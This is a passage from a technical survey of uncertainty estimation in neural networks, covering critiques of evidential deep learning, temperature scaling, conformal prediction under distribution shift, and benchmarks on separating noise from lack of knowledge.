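where Nₖ is the number of training images in class k. A class with 4,000 images and a density of 0.02 gets 80 units of evidence. Far from the training data the density is close to zero, so the evidence fades as it does in Denœux's distance-based classifier. A 2022 version, the natural posterior network, uses one density for all classes and can also predict numbers and counts. Both versions minimize the log loss averaged over the Dirichlet, minus λ times the Dirichlet's entropy. The constant λ sets how strongly the loss favours spread-out distributions.

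Deep evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2020, predicts a number instead of a class. The network outputs the prediction γ and three positive numbers, ν, α and β. It estimates the variance of the noise as β / (α − 1) and divides this by ν to estimate the epistemic variance of the prediction. In Bayesian statistics, ν is the number of earlier measurements that would give the same knowledge of the mean.

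### Labels carry no information about ignorance

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, asked whether any such loss can teach a network to represent its lack of knowledge. Ordinary training can teach probabilities because labels are samples from the true class probabilities, and a proper scoring rule is lowest on average when the forecast matches them. To learn a Dirichlet in the same way, a network would need samples of whole probability vectors, but none exist because the true probabilities for a given input are fixed. A second-order distribution such as a Dirichlet describes a belief about those fixed probabilities, so the data contain no correct distribution for it to match.

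A coin shows what happens when the loss is only an average over the second-order distribution. Suppose a coin has landed heads six times in ten tosses, and the mean of the Dirichlet is 0.6. The loss of Sensoy and colleagues without its penalty, averaged over the tosses, is then

0.48 · (1 + 1 / (S + 1)).

The loss is 0.517 for a total strength S of 12 but only 0.4805 for a strength of 1,000, and it keeps falling as S grows. The best output therefore represents complete certainty that the chance of heads is 0.6, and it would be the same after 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

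This happens because of the same inequality that guarantees that averaging helps deep ensembles. It holds for both the Brier score and log loss, so a network that outputs a spread of possible probabilities does no better than one that puts all its weight on their mean, and usually does worse.

In 2023 the same three researchers extended the argument from particular losses to scoring rules in general, and concluded that there is virtually no proper scoring rule for second-order distributions. Two bags of coins illustrate the difficulty. One bag holds only fair coins, while half the coins in the other have two heads and half have two tails. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once and returns it. Both bags produce heads half the time, so a score that depends only on the forecast and the result gives any forecast the same expected value for both bags. The score therefore can't be lowest for the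 forecast "all fair" with the first bag and for "half and half" with the second.

Shen and colleagues point out that the 2023 result applies only to scores that compare a second-order forecast with labels. If a target distribution is available from another source, a network can learn it by minimizing the divergence from it.

Bengs and colleagues see a prior as unavoidable, since Bayesian inference balances the data against it. EDL losses include a penalty that pulls the Dirichlet towards a flat one, which looks like a prior. But the 2022 paper contained a mistake in its analysis of the penalty. It claimed that if the penalty's weight λ is too large, the Dirichlet never narrows to a single point however much data there is, and that if λ is too small, uncertainty need not fall as data are added.

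Both proofs took the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to be zero, which is correct for discrete outcomes but not for a density. A uniform density on an interval of width w has entropy log w, which goes to minus infinity as w shrinks to zero. Since the loss subtracts λ times the entropy, a distribution concentrated on one point has infinite loss for any positive λ. Shen and colleagues found this error and concluded that the claim about small λ fails. The claim about large λ holds in a stronger form, because the best Dirichlet has nonzero width for every positive λ. The coin example is unaffected, since it has no penalty.

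### Why the regression version seems to work

The regression loss has a more basic fault, which Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, traced to its four outputs. The loss sees the data only through a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian, the t-distribution. Its centre is γ, its tails depend on α, and its squared width is

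β(1 + ν) / (να).

Different values of β and ν can give the same likelihood for every possible observation. With α = 2, the curve has a squared width of 9 both when β = 9 and ν = 1 and when β = 1.64 and ν = 0.1. The first pair gives an estimated noise variance of 9 and an epistemic variance of 9, while the second gives 1.64 and 16.4, and the data cannot determine which split is right. The loss also has a penalty that multiplies the prediction error by 2ν + α, but this pushes ν towards zero whatever the data are.

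Even so, the method often gives sensible-looking results. Meinert and colleagues repeated an experiment by Amini and colleagues, using 1,000 points from a cubic curve with added noise of standard deviation 3. In 50 training runs, the epistemic uncertainty was large outside the range of the training data, as it should be. But the estimated standard deviation of the noise reached only about 0.7, while the width of the t-distribution was close to 3.

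Meinert and colleagues then tracked the outputs during training and found that the penalty reduced ν faster where the network's early errors were large. Much of that difference remained when training ended, so the supposed epistemic uncertainty reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. They call the method a heuristic whose values are meaningful only relative to each other, and suggest using the width of the t-distribution for noise and 1/√ν as a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty. They also change the penalty so that noisy regions are less likely to look unfamiliar.

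### What the distribution should be compared with

The data contain no correct second-order distribution, so a critic has to say what a good one would look like. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a reference distribution. It is the distribution of predictions an ordinary model would make for one input if it were trained separately on many new training sets of the same size from the same source. Jain and Bates approximate this distribution with the bootstrap. For the coin, it is the distribution of the share of heads over many repetitions of the same number of tosses.

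Jürgens and colleagues then show that EDL losses do not generally recover this distribution. Some losses average the probabilities over the second-order distribution and then compute the loss of that average. Deep evidential regression does this, as does one of the losses that Sensoy and colleagues rejected. Such a loss depends only on the mean, so a Dirichlet with strength 12 and one with strength 1,000 score equally well if their means agree. Other losses compute the loss for each set of probabilities and then average. Minimizing these leads to complete certainty unless they include a penalty. With a penalty, the distribution that minimizes the loss can still differ from the reference, depending on λ.

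They accept that many uses need only relative uncertainty. Out-of-distribution detection, for example, works if unfamiliar inputs tend to get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. A user who reads a "don't know" mass of 0.09 as a measured amount of ignorance makes a stronger claim.

### The fixed target

Shen and colleagues calculated exactly what models learn when trained with these losses. They first showed that several losses with different justifications are the same up to constants. These include the 2019 loss for prior networks on familiar data, the loss for posterior networks, and the loss for belief matching, which combines the averaged log loss with a divergence from a flat Dirichlet.

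Suppose the true class probabilities for an input are η₁ to η_K. If the network outputs a Dirichlet Q, its expected loss on that input is

−Σₖ ηₖ · E_Q[log pₖ] + λ · KL(Q ‖ flat Dirichlet).

Multiplying the flat density by p₁^(η₁/λ) · … · p_K^(η_K/λ) gives another Dirichlet, apart from a constant. The two terms therefore combine into a single divergence:

λ · KL(Q ‖ Dirichlet(1 + η₁/λ, …, 1 + η_K/λ)) + constant.

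This is lowest when Q equals the Dirichlet on the right, whose parameters are the prior parameters plus 1/λ times the true class probabilities. The number of training examples does not appear in these parameters.

Take ten classes, a prior of ones and λ = 0.01. An image that clearly shows a dog has a target of 101 for dog and 1 for each other class. An image that could equally be one of many dogs or wolves, in proportions of 60 to 40, has a target of 61 for dog, 41 for wolf and 1 for the rest. The total strength is 10 + 100 = 110 for both images, so the "don't know" mass is 10/110, or about 0.09. It is the same after a thousand training examples or a million. Only λ and the number of classes change it:

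| λ | Total strength | "Don't know" mass | Probability of dog for the clear image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.01 | 0.991 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.001 | 0.9991 |

This happens because EDL adds a prior penalty for every example, whereas Bayesian inference weighs all the data against one prior. After N tosses of a coin, the Bayesian parameters are one plus the counts of each side, so they keep growing with N. In EDL, the prior penalty grows along with the data. EDL's best output is the one that Bayes' rule would give after exactly 1/λ tosses in which each side came up in its true proportion.

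With λ = 0.01 and a true chance of heads of 0.6, the standard deviation of the EDL distribution is 0.048 however many times the coin is tossed. The reference distribution has a standard deviation of 0.049 after 100 tosses, which happens to be close, but 0.0049 after 10,000. Setting λ to one over the number of training examples would correct this for the coin but not for an image classifier, because each image would then get as much evidence as if the whole training set consisted of copies of it.

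The target also affects the estimate of noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which EDL methods measure by the expected entropy. For a fair coin, the expected entropy should be 0.693, but the target gives 0.65 with λ = 0.1 and 0.69 with λ = 0.01.

According to Shen and colleagues, the original squared-error loss also has a fixed target, but no simple formula describes it. Their version of this loss penalizes all evidence, whereas the penalty of Sensoy and colleagues leaves out evidence for the true class. The original still has a fixed target despite this difference, because the best output for any loss that averages a separate term for each example depends on the label probabilities and the constants in the loss, not on the number of examples. When an image's class is certain, the original loss keeps falling as evidence for that class grows, so the "don't know" mass tends to zero.

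The theorem describes a network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible expected loss. Real training stops short of this, so a network may be less certain where it has seen few examples, but that uncertainty comes from imperfect fitting, as it does in random-set networks. The theorem also applies only to inputs that the loss covers. Unless training includes unfamiliar inputs, the loss does not determine how much evidence a network trained to classify cats and dogs will output when shown a bird.

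### Experiments with the trained networks

Shen and colleagues checked these predictions by training EDL networks on samples of increasing size. Test accuracy rose with more data, but the mutual information, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, stayed almost constant. Their aleatoric uncertainty estimates changed with λ, as the formula implies.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested how well epistemic uncertainty detected four kinds of unfamiliar images. Smaller values of λ always gave a higher AUROC. So λ, which is supposed to express a prior belief, works as a tuning parameter for a detector, and the best value sets the largest target gap between the evidence on familiar images and the flat prior.

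Shen and colleagues therefore interpret EDL as a form of energy-based OOD detection, which computes a score from the sum of the exponentials of a network's raw outputs. This sum should be large for familiar inputs and small for others. In the earlier softmax example, the first cat photograph had raw scores of 2 and −1, and the second had −4 and −7. Softmax gave both of them 0.95 for cat, but the sums are 7.8 and 0.02. An EDL network keeps this total as evidence, while softmax removes it by dividing. Keeping the total can help the network detect unfamiliar inputs, even if it does not measure how much the network has learned.

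To test this interpretation, they replaced the Dirichlet-based loss with a squared error between the logarithms of the outputs and of their targets, and detection was about as good as before. They also found that belief matching was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but could not separate familiar from unfamiliar regions in a two-dimensional toy problem. Success on photographs therefore seems to depend partly on the features a network learns.

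The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the uncertainty score. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs of many kinds of objects. Each of the last three methods trains one network to imitate the varied predictions of several networks or several dropout samples.

| Method | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original EDL loss | 0.962 | 0.863 |
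| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.874 |
| Prior network (2019 version) | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| Posterior network | 0.944 | 0.863 |
| Natural posterior network | 0.178 | 0.263 |
| Distilled dropout | 0.891 | 0.839 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.890 |
| Distilled bootstrap | 0.972 | 0.896 |

The natural posterior network usually gave unfamiliar images lower uncertainty scores than familiar ones. Its AUROC on house numbers rose to 0.67 when the score was the entropy of the Dirichlet, so the results depend on the formula as well as the network. The prior network did badly even though its training included unfamiliar images, and removing batch normalization, a common step that rescales signals inside a network, improved its results. Shen and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method, but these large differences suggest that some methods might do better with more tuning.

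### Replies to the criticism

Some supporters keep the method but claim less for it. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) use EDL to predict which search results people will click. Their model multiplies the probability that someone looks at a position on the page by the probability that the item there attracts them, and it outputs a distribution for each probability. They prove that the model's likelihood is highest when each distribution shrinks to a point. They still defend the approach as a useful heuristic, citing Meinert and colleagues, and they discuss an entropy term as a common way to keep the distributions spread out.

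Making this reply means accepting the theorem and no longer claiming that the size of the uncertainty is meaningful. That is reasonable when a user needs only a ranking and tests show that the ranking works on the inputs in question. The click model may also have an advantage over image classifiers, because its likelihood includes how often each item was shown and clicked. Repeated displays of one item are like repeated tosses of one coin, whereas each photograph used to train a classifier usually has a single label.

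Density-based evidence, as in posterior networks, leads the network to output little evidence far from the training data, where the loss does not constrain its output. On familiar data, however, the theorem still applies. The formula for the evidence contains the number of training images, but the loss pulls the total towards 1/λ, so training must adjust the densities to cancel any growth in that number.

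The method also relies on the network's features. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with only two features so they could plot them. The estimated density was low in empty regions, as intended, but the network had placed many unfamiliar images in the same region as the familiar ones.

Distillation is the reply that addresses the theorem directly, because it replaces the fixed target. An engineer trains many networks, then trains one more to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits their predictions for each training image. If the networks agree more as data are added, the target becomes narrower. Malinin and colleagues had already distilled deep ensembles this way, and others had distilled the varying outputs of dropout. Shen and colleagues add a bootstrap version, in which each of 100 networks trains on a random 80% of the training images.

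Shen and colleagues found that the uncertainty of their distilled network fell steadily as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, the network had only a small advantage in out-of-distribution detection, and belief matching did slightly better on house numbers. They report a clearer advantage for distilled ensembles and bootstraps on CIFAR-100 and in selective prediction.

Distillation loses much of EDL's original appeal. Prediction still takes one pass, but training now needs 100 networks instead of one, and detection performance fell when fewer were used, especially on CIFAR-100. The target also differs somewhat from the reference distribution. Two random samples of 80% of the training images share most of their images, so the resulting predictions vary less than predictions from new data sets would. For a simple average, the standard deviation is half as large. And because the final network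 learns to match the others only on training images, it is not directly trained to reproduce their disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

Other work tries to make EDL train better. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, report that the original form, which sets negative scores to zero, reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, far below an ordinary softmax network. If all of an image's scores are negative, every class has zero evidence. Small changes in the scores don't change the evidence, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from that image. The penalty for misleading evidence makes this worse because it pushes misclassified images towards zero evidence. Smoother functions keep the evidence above zero, but their gradients still become very small as it approaches zero.

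Pandey and colleagues add a term to the loss that encourages evidence for the true class, and they introduce new functions for turning scores into evidence. They describe their work as orthogonal to the criticism of what evidential uncertainty means. The new term can help a network learn from difficult images, but it does not solve the problem of the fixed target. Because it too acts on one example at a time, the best output still does not depend on how much data the network has seen.

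## Correcting confidence on held-out data

Bayesian, belief-function and evidential methods all try to make the model represent what it does not know. Other researchers instead measure a trained network's errors on held-out labelled data and adjust its outputs to match. They make only claims that anyone can check by counting, for example that 90% of the true answers fall inside the sets of answers the method returns. The adjustment is quick and works with any model, but it assumes that the held-out data resemble the data the model is later used on.

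### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, introduced earlier, puts one positive number T, the temperature, into the softmax formula:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)).

A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Engineers keep the network's weights fixed and choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out data.

Suppose a two-class network scores its chosen class 3 points above the other on each of 100 held-out photographs. Its confidence is 0.95 each time, but it is right on only 82 of them. The log loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.82, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.5 points, so the temperature T is about 2. Dividing by T halves every other gap too, so the confidence for a photograph with a gap of 6 points falls from 0.998 to 0.95.

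Dividing the scores by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. But with more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs looks more certain. Suppose the top class in one photograph has a single rival 1 point behind, while the top class in another has five rivals, each 3 points behind. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.73 and 0.80. At T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.47, so the second photograph now looks less certain.

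Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of their 110-layer CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 1.3%. More flexible corrections did no better. One gave each class its own factor, but the fitted factors were nearly equal. Another, which recombined all 100 scores, fitted about 10,000 parameters on 5,000 photographs and raised the ECE to 25.5%. The overconfidence of 2017 networks was therefore fairly uniform, and a single number could correct it.

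A single temperature can't correct errors that differ between groups. In the earlier example, predictions with a confidence of 0.9 were 100% accurate at one hospital and 80% accurate at the other. The best temperature there is 1, so scaling leaves the confidences unchanged. The temperature also stays fixed when the inputs change, which is why calibration gets worse on distorted images.

### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

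Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, returns a set of possible answers instead of a probability. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the common version, split conformal prediction. With 999 labelled calibration examples, none of them used in training, and an error target of 10%, it works as follows:

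1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits an input badly, such as one minus the probability the network gives to that class.
2. Compute this score for the true class of each calibration example.
3. Sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

For n calibration examples and an error target α, the rank in step 3 is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for wolf and 0.1 for cat. The scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the method returns {dog, wolf}.

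The method guarantees that

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. The set contains the true answer if that rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. The proof uses no property of the network, so the guarantee holds for a badly trained model as well as for a good one.

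Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A program can meet a 90% coverage target exactly by ignoring its input and returning the full list of classes 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Researchers therefore also report the size of the sets.

### What the average leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and new inputs. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random for calibration, tested on the other 49,000, and repeated this 1,000 times. Mean coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the draws reached 90%, so someone who calibrates once has only a slightly better than even chance of reaching the target.

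A slightly higher threshold, calculated from the binomial distribution, easily corrects this problem. It reached the target in 90.4% of the draws and increased the average set size from 1.8 classes to 2.0.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee only holds on average over inputs. Suppose 90% of the calibration photographs show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, and the sets contain the true answer for 93% of the daytime scenes but only 63% of the night scenes. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%, which meets the guarantee. An engineer can calibrate day and night separately, given enough labelled examples of each. But the engineer has to choose the groups in advance, and Long and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for each input is generally impossible without assumptions about the data.

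Methods can still aim for more even coverage. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on mixtures of ordinary and distorted CIFAR-10 images. The paper's method produced larger prediction sets for inputs it estimated to be less reliable, and it had higher coverage than other methods within groups of inputs of similar reliability. All the methods reached 90% coverage overall, so the experiment shows more evenly distributed coverage rather than a recovery of lost coverage.

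### Reweighting the calibration data

Under distribution shift, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the guarantee fails. If night scenes make up half the photographs in use instead of a tenth, coverage in the example above falls to 0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 63% = 78%, with the same network and threshold.

For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proposed weighting each calibration score by

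w(x) = density of x among the new inputs / density of x among the old inputs.

A night scene gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and a daytime scene 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, so one night scene counts as much as nine daytime ones. The threshold is the lowest score with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. The total includes the new input's weight, which the method assigns to an infinitely high score. This weighting restores average coverage of at least 90%.

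Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that coverage then varies more from one calibration set to the next. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which gives about 360 for the 1,000 calibration photographs in the example.

Some theoretical guarantees are much more pessimistic because they depend on the largest weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a case where the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. A bound based on the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although the effective sample size falls by less than a quarter under the formula above.

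The larger difficulty is finding the weights. According to *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025), the early work assumed that the density ratio is known or can be estimated precisely. One way to estimate it is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no labels from the new setting. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, an input with a predicted probability of 0.8 of being new gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For photographs, whose densities are very hard to estimate, errors in estimating the ratio can undo the correction.

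The theorem also requires the old distribution to have nonzero density wherever new inputs can occur, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states explicitly. For example, if a cat-and-dog classifier is given an image of a bird, no weighting of the calibration examples can make them represent it.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the same approach works for label shift, with weights based on how common each class is. In the earlier disease example, where the share of sick patients falls from half to a tenth in a new clinic, sick patients get a weight of 0.2 and healthy ones 1.8. The new clinic may not know its share of sick patients, so *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) computes a range of plausible weights and uses the highest threshold that any of them would give, which makes the prediction sets larger.

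### Allowing for a limited shift

If nobody can describe the shift, a user can still assume a limit on its size. Total variation distance is the smallest share of cases that one would have to replace to turn one distribution into another. If it is at most ρ, coverage falls by at most ρ:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ρ.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a result of this form. Raising the share of night scenes from 10% to 50% shifts the distribution by a distance of 0.4, so the bound guarantees only 50% coverage, while actual coverage in the example is 78%. The bound is low because it allows for the worst possible replacements.

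A user can restore 90% coverage by aiming for 90% plus ρ on the calibration data, provided ρ is below 10%. Otherwise, the replaced cases alone could cause all the errors allowed, and only a set containing every possible answer guarantees 90% coverage.

Aolaritei and colleagues add a second allowance, ε, for small changes that affect every case, such as noise in an image. Their threshold is

(the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores) + ε,

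with a small correction for the number of examples. They tested it on photographs of animals from automatic cameras, with 182 classes, calibrating on one group of cameras and testing on others. Reaching 90% coverage took sets of about seven classes. However, they found suitable values of ρ and ε by comparing coverage on the labelled test images, which a user at a new site would not have. They list automatic estimation of these values as future work.

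Long and colleagues measured how much such allowances enlarge the prediction sets in two tasks. The first used ImageNet photographs with mild motion blur. The second predicted a vehicle's position six seconds ahead, and for this they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning ones. The prediction set in the second task is a circle around the predicted point, so its size is measured by its radius.

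| Task | Method | Mean coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs | Ordinary split conformal | 87.4% | 1.8 classes |
| Blurred photographs | Shift allowance, average guarantee | 90.7% | 2.5 classes |
| Blurred photographs | Shift allowance, guarantee for most calibration sets | 96.0% | 6.8 classes |
| Turning vehicles | Ordinary split conformal | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| Turning vehicles | Shift allowance, average guarantee | 90.5% | 30.2 m |
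| Turning vehicles | Shift allowance, guarantee for most calibration sets | 96.9% | 36.7 m |

Without a shift, the stricter guarantee added only 0.2 classes to the set in the best case. Under mild blur, it raised the typical set from 2.5 classes to 6.8, partly because this version uses a looser correction for the calibration sample. For the turning vehicles, even the average guarantee more than doubled the circle's area.

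These figures are also favourable to the method, because the allowance for the photographs was tuned to give 90% coverage at the mildest level of distortion and was too small for stronger levels. Long and colleagues state that every method of this kind needs the user to supply the size of the shift.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) instead trains the model so that the scores are distributed more similarly before and after the shift. This gives smaller prediction sets than a worst-case allowance does, but the model makes larger prediction errors and the worst-case guarantee no longer holds.

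### Adjusting as the answers arrive

Sometimes the true answers become known soon after the predictions, as with forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand. Online methods use them to keep correcting the threshold. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule in 2021, which replaces the fixed error target α with a working target αₜ and updates it after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

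Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working target by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises the target by 0.001, so nine successes offset one miss.

The working target can't drift far, because the method returns every possible answer and cannot miss once the target falls to zero, and returns an empty set and always misses once it reaches one. Adding up the updates shows that the average error over T cases differs from 10% by at most 91/T, which is less than one percentage point after 10,000 cases. This bound holds for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not.

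But the result applies only to the average over time. The sets may miss many answers in a row just after a sudden shift, then be too large later, which brings the average back up. The rule also helps little when the answers take months to arrive or never do, as with many medical diagnoses.

Keeping the running total of errors within its limit requires larger prediction sets, even in stable conditions. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) finds that the smallest possible excess in set size over T cases grows like log T, T^(1/3) or √T, depending on when one evaluates performance. These rates assume that the data do not drift, so the excess under a real shift is still an open question.

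### Objections, and combining the approaches

A Bayesian can object that conformal prediction offers only an average over patients, while a doctor needs to know about the patient she is treating. A posterior gives a probability for that patient, but it is right only if the prior and the model are right, and nobody can check it on a single case. Checking requires a group of similar cases, which a user could calibrate on directly. The objection is therefore strongest where labelled examples are scarce and experts have reliable knowledge to put into a prior.

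A conformal set does not show why it is large or small, as supporters of belief functions can point out. The set {dog, wolf} may come from a blurred photograph or from a network that has seen few wolves. A small set can also be misleading. If softmax gives a bird a 0.95 probability of being a cat, the method returns {cat}, as it would for a clear photograph of a cat. No choice of threshold fixes these problems, because the sets can only be as informative as the scores behind them.

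The usual reply is to improve the scores. The coverage proof holds for any score fixed before calibration, so an engineer can take the score from a Bayesian or belief-function model. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise treat conformal prediction and calibration as complements to the methods they survey.

For a Bayesian model that predicts a number, for example, the score can be the absolute error divided by the model's standard deviation. If the threshold is 2, a prediction with a standard deviation of 1 gets an interval of ±2, and one with a standard deviation of 3 gets ±6. If the approximate posterior is poor, average coverage still holds, but the intervals are too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

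For a belief-function network, the score can be one minus the plausibility of a class. The blurred photograph in the earlier example had plausibilities of 0.9 for dog, 0.4 for wolf and 0.1 for cat, so the scores are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and a threshold of 0.7 gives the set {dog, wolf}. Calibration also links the network's outputs to observed frequencies, a link that critics say belief functions lack, whether or not the masses measure ignorance.

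Combining the approaches does not remove the need for exchangeable data. Under distribution shift, if the underlying model's uncertainty estimates are higher on unfamiliar inputs, the sets grow there and coverage may fall less, but the theorem no longer limits how far it can fall. A guarantee then requires assuming a limit on the shift. Without labels from the new setting, the user must choose that limit in advance by judgement, much like a Bayesian prior.

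## Can noise and lack of knowledge be told apart?

A network may output the prediction set {dog, wolf} because the photograph is blurred or because the training set had too few wolves, and the two cases call for different responses. If the photograph is blurred, more training examples will not help much, and an expert may not be able to identify the animal either. The sensible response is caution, such as slowing the car or taking another photograph. If the training set had too few wolves, an expert can identify the animal, and more photographs of wolves will improve later predictions. A system that mistakes noise for lack of knowledge will waste its labelling budget on blurred photographs, while the opposite mistake leaves errors that a few more examples would have corrected.

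Active learning and out-of-distribution detection both depend on the distinction. In active learning, a system choosing which inputs people should label next should prefer those with high epistemic uncertainty. In out-of-distribution detection, it should flag the bird but not the blurred cat. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal popularized the distinction in computer vision in 2017. They defined epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data can explain away. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) calls this the field's most-cited definition. Kendall and Gal supported their method by showing that its epistemic estimates shrank as the training set grew. This is weak evidence that the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because an estimate of total uncertainty would usually shrink too.

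### Paired estimates that rise and fall together

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested on ImageNet whether noise and lack of knowledge can be separated, using the same pre-trained network for every method. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation, SNGP and evidential deep learning, output a spread of predictions. The entropy formula for Bayesian averaging can split this spread into an aleatoric estimate (noise) and an epistemic estimate (lack of knowledge).

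If the split works, some images should score high on one estimate and low on the other. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two estimates using rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. A second formula for splitting the uncertainty gave similar results.

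Noise and lack of knowledge are partly correlated in ImageNet, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in the training set and a network therefore knows less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, well below what they observed. They conclude that no existing method separated the two in its estimates.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested single scores on separate tasks. For epistemic uncertainty, they tested how well each score distinguished distorted photographs from undistorted ones. For aleatoric uncertainty, they compared each score with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same image, and nearly all methods had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. It detected distortion best, but its score was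 almost unrelated to human disagreement. Because its correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions was only 0.15, the researchers suggest combining separate scores of this kind.

The suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The Mahalanobis method had been tuned on distortions of the same kind and strength as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next distortion strength. Distortion also removes information from an image, so part of the uncertainty it adds is noise. A low correlation between two scores does not prove that they measure the right things, since a random number would also be unrelated to noise.

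A better test needs data for which the correct answer is known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, created such data for regression. Mucsányi is one of the authors. They kept the inputs from 13 real data sets but generated the values to predict from random functions with known noise. They could then calculate which functions remained plausible after the training data, and how uncertain a model ought to be. For squared error, the expected loss at an input is

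noise + posterior variance + (posterior mean − model's prediction)².

Noise is the aleatoric part. The posterior variance measures how much the plausible functions differ, and the last term measures how far the model's prediction is from the best prediction available given the data. Wizgall and colleagues count both as epistemic.

The correct values of noise and posterior variance are themselves correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.42 across the tasks. The table shows the correlation between each method's two estimates, and how far it exceeds the correlation between the correct values under two definitions of epistemic uncertainty.

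| Method | Correlation of the two estimates | Excess, counting posterior variance only | Excess, counting the model's error too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP variant | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

On this evidence, most methods' estimates are much less entangled than the ImageNet figures suggest. The two benchmarks' results are compatible because one tested classifying photographs and the other tested predicting numbers from small tables. On ImageNet, the correlations were far above the estimated natural level, so the criticism still applies there.

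Low entanglement did not guarantee accurate estimates. The rank correlation between estimated and correct epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 across 17 methods, and evidential deep learning was among the worst. The range for noise was 0.42 to 0.86. The SNGP variant and another model based on Gaussian processes did best for both.

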